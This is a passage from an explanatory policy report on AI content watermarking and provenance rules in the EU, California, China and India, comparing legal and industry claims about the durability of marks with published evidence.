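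Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the second draft required a publicly readable watermark, which is now only one of these options. The choice affects the error rate. An interface that sent every picture to several detectors would accumulate false alarms from all of them, while a signpost would avoid most of those false alarms because the checker would run only one detector. But the signpost must also survive processing, and an attacker could erase or forge it. It needs only a few bits, so it should survive better than an account identifier.

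By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers, and 266 had signed at least one of its two sections, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list of providers doesn't include ElevenLabs, Luma, Runway, TikTok or X. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the law, but they have to demonstrate compliance in other ways and may face closer scrutiny, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

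The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate. Enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow it, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. A company with thorough paperwork and a weak watermark may still be safer from enforcement than the evidence justifies, because the code is much more specific about procedures than about results.

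Breaking the marking rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The last grace period ended only on 2 December, so it is too early to judge how strictly authorities will apply the rule.

On the same day, a ban took effect on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. For this material, a ban fits the evidence better than a marking rule, since labels don't prevent the harm.

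The Commission also approved the content of its guidelines on the AI Act's transparency rules on 20 July 2026, but they will apply only after formal adoption, which has to wait for all the language versions (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Under the guidelines, hidden marks are one way to comply with Article 50(2), but marks that users can't perceive are not enough by themselves to meet the separate duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot (European Commission, 2026).

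Ball sees a similar gap in the marking rule. Even when a company fully complies, someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. For pictures, the code requires a public detector whenever the public may see the content, but people still have to suspect the picture and look for the tool. For text, companies can limit the detector to verified experts, so most readers cannot check. The law also requires some visible labels, mainly on deepfakes, but the people and organisations that use the AI system are responsible for those.

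### Platforms in the EU, California, China and India

Platforms are the main gap in the EU's approach. The code only encourages signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve metadata. A social network may therefore delete a picture's existing metadata, while an AI editing tool has to try to keep it. According to Garina, the draft guidelines didn't generally treat a platform that only hosts other people's content as a user of the AI system. The largest platforms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the provider section and also own large platforms, so they could preserve metadata there without waiting for anyone else.

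California's AI Transparency Act goes further on platforms and on how hard the marks must be to remove. It requires both visible and hidden disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. As in the EU, this applies only as far as is technically feasible. Large providers must mark images, video and audio and offer a detection tool, but the act doesn't cover text, according to CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp*.

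AB 853 amended the act, moving its start to 2 August 2026 and adding duties for large online platforms. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* reports that from 2027 these platforms may not strip provenance data that complies with recognised standards. They must also show users provenance information, according to Starling Lab's list of laws (2026). A later bill, AB 2713, sought to make platforms share this information in a way that protects the people who create content, according to a California Assembly analysis.

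California's law places duties on platforms, where tests have found heavy losses of provenance data. In The Washington Post's test, none of eight platforms kept a video's Content Credentials. Even if a platform keeps the data, the old manifest fails validation in a resized video unless the platform signs a new one. Whether the law leads platforms to sign new manifests will matter more than whether some metadata remains in the file.

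China requires visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Its measures, in force since September 2025, require the hidden label to be in the file's metadata and only encourage watermarks. Unlike the EU's marking rule, they also bind platforms and users, as Verfassungsblog points out. Platforms' duty to read the metadata and pass it on can compensate for some of its fragility, but it doesn't help once a screenshot has removed the hidden label or a file has moved to a foreign platform with no such duty.

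India's rules focus on intermediaries, the services that carry other people's content. According to Verfassungsblog, this makes it natural to give intermediaries the job of recognising synthetic media, whereas the EU gives it to the companies that make the generators. An intermediary can examine everything that passes through its service, including content from generators that add no mark. But it knows much less than a generator's provider about how that generator marks its output, and without the provider's help it may have to rely on classifiers. Combining the European and Indian approaches would work better than using either alone.

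### Industry and legislative claims beside the evidence

The table below compares some of these requirements and several other statements with the evidence. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* introduces the company's research on checking media. The statement from DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, comes from an article on trust in online media (DigiCert, 2026). A briefing for the Virginia General Assembly defines what it means for a label to be persistent. IPTC's statement comes from its commentary on the European code.

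Some of the statements describe what should happen rather than what already happens. We judge those by whether current technology and practice can achieve it.

| Claim or requirement | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| California's act: marks "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" | A screenshot removes metadata, and one attack cut detection of SynthID from 100% to about 21% | Unsupported |
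| European code, for images: marks that "maintain intended performance levels under varying conditions" | In Google's test, SynthID-O was still detectable in 98% of images after the harshest combined changes, but attacks often succeed | Supported for ordinary processing only |
| European code, for text: the same requirement, including after paraphrasing | Paraphrasing often defeats detection, especially in short passages | Unsupported |
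| Virginia General Assembly: labels that "remain intact through transformations like editing, compression, or sharing" | Good image watermarks usually do, but metadata usually doesn't | Supported for ordinary processing only, and only for watermarks |
| DigiCert: a "tamperproof record" should travel with media "no matter how often it is re-shared" | None of eight platforms kept a test video's credentials, and researchers changed a signed image's time-stamp without validators noticing | Unsupported |
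| Google's researchers: making outside attacks on SynthID "computationally infeasible at scale" | The Waterloo attack takes at most two minutes per image on one GPU | Unsupported |
| AI Frontiers: combining methods makes it "far harder to sever the record from the content" | A watermark often survives when metadata is lost, but AI regeneration can remove both | Supported for ordinary processing only |
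| Microsoft: "Resilient, trustworthy technologies can help people determine" whether content came from a camera or from AI | Watermarks have exposed widely shared fakes, but cameras have signed AI images | Supported for ordinary processing only |
| IPTC: "no technical solution currently meets all four of those criteria" in the AI Act | Metadata is easy to lose, and watermark detectors don't yet work together | Supported |

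The judgement on Google's aim is the least clear-cut because it depends on what counts as "at scale". The cost of attacking a million images would stop many spammers but not a government.

DigiCert is right about what viewers need, but the technology doesn't justify the word "tamperproof". A digital signature is at best tamper-evident, and it can't stop anyone from deleting the whole record. The briefing for the Virginia General Assembly correctly lists "tamper-evident" separately from "persistent".

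The cautious statements match the evidence best. IPTC admits a limit of the technology it promotes, and Microsoft says only that the tools "can help". Claims about permanence or about records that follow content everywhere match the evidence worst, and these would matter most to someone relying on a signal to deter deliberate misuse.

### Do the laws assume too much?

Microsoft researchers consider some legal requirements technically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder. Amateurs can remove visible watermarks, and skilled attackers can strip invisible ones. The researchers fear that rushing unreliable systems to market could damage public trust in all provenance methods. They want lawmakers to raise their expectations gradually, as the technology improves.

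The warning is correct about permanent marks. It is less persuasive as an objection to the laws as a whole, because both the EU and California require only what is technically feasible, though that qualifier also makes it hard to tell what the laws require. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome because the rules apply to its AI products. When MIT Technology Review asked whether Microsoft would follow the study's recommendations on its own platforms, the company made no binding commitment. It has since signed the European code.

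Vague language was common in earlier proposals. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 bills and laws, most of them American, from January 2022 to the start of January 2025. Seven had become law and 36 had failed. Six of the bills didn't define artificial intelligence. The paper found mismatches between what policymakers discussed and what the technology could do, and it notes that public debate often uses "AI watermarking" for metadata, hidden patterns and detectors alike. A legislator who doesn't distinguish these can easily require metadata to survive a screenshot. The European code is much clearer, because it defines each technique and explains why plain text needs different treatment.

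Adoption of AI watermarking has grown greatly since RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) suggested that hype was hiding the practical problems that had kept watermarks from spreading in other fields, such as copyright management. But RAND's wider concern about the system as a whole still stands, because platforms often fail to read the marks.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) opposes compulsory labels altogether, arguing that they would do little about disinformation, deepfakes and intellectual property disputes. It proposes voluntary labels for all content, whether made by humans or AI, through standards such as C2PA.

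Covering human-made content is a good idea because authentic footage can benefit from a signed record. So far, voluntary adoption has been low even among news publishers, who have a stronger interest than most in proving where their pictures came from. Hardly any of the images that IPTC's crawler checked on news websites had Content Credentials. Relying on C2PA alone would also leave nothing to detect after a screenshot.

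### The case for imperfect marks

Supporters can defend the rules without claiming that marks are permanent. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that deceiving the public would become "significantly harder" if the industry adopted Microsoft's framework. He accepted that governments and other skilled actors could still get round the framework. According to The Decoder, he thinks it would deal with a large part of the problem but not solve it.

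The Maduro and McConnell hoaxes support his claim in cases where people are careless and images are shared in ordinary ways. But nobody knows what share of deceptive images comes from people this careless, so "a large part" is still a guess.

There is better evidence that legal duties change what companies do. Companies have commercial reasons not to mark their output. In Uuk's summary of a Politico article, a Cambridge researcher points to evidence that engagement with media falls significantly once people know AI made it. OpenAI built a text watermark years ago but did not release it, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026). Fábrega and colleagues cite reports that in 2024 the company held it back partly because it feared people would use ChatGPT less.

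OpenAI announced its text watermark two months after the marking duty began to apply, and in ChatGPT limited it to the EU, which is strong evidence that the law was the reason. Anthropic also said it was complying with the AI Act, but it applied its watermark worldwide, so a European rule changed what people in other countries receive. Anthropic also attaches signed C2PA metadata to supported files, according to KO Insights' *Watermarking comes to AI content, but what does it mean?* (2026).

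The law could require these companies to add a watermark but couldn't ensure that it would survive a rewrite. The code is meant to close this gap over time by requiring companies to keep testing their marks as the state of the art advances, so a method that is acceptable in 2026 might not be in 2028. Verfassungsblog, otherwise critical of the code, finds this flexible approach generally convincing.

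Flexibility works only if somebody can tell when the state of the art has changed. If each company tests its own watermark with its own benchmark, an authority can't easily compare the results, and a company has little to gain from publishing a better method, since it would then be held to a higher standard. Shared tests would change that. The code provides for a task force to work on public benchmarks and organised attacks on current marks, but it only encourages signatories to take part.
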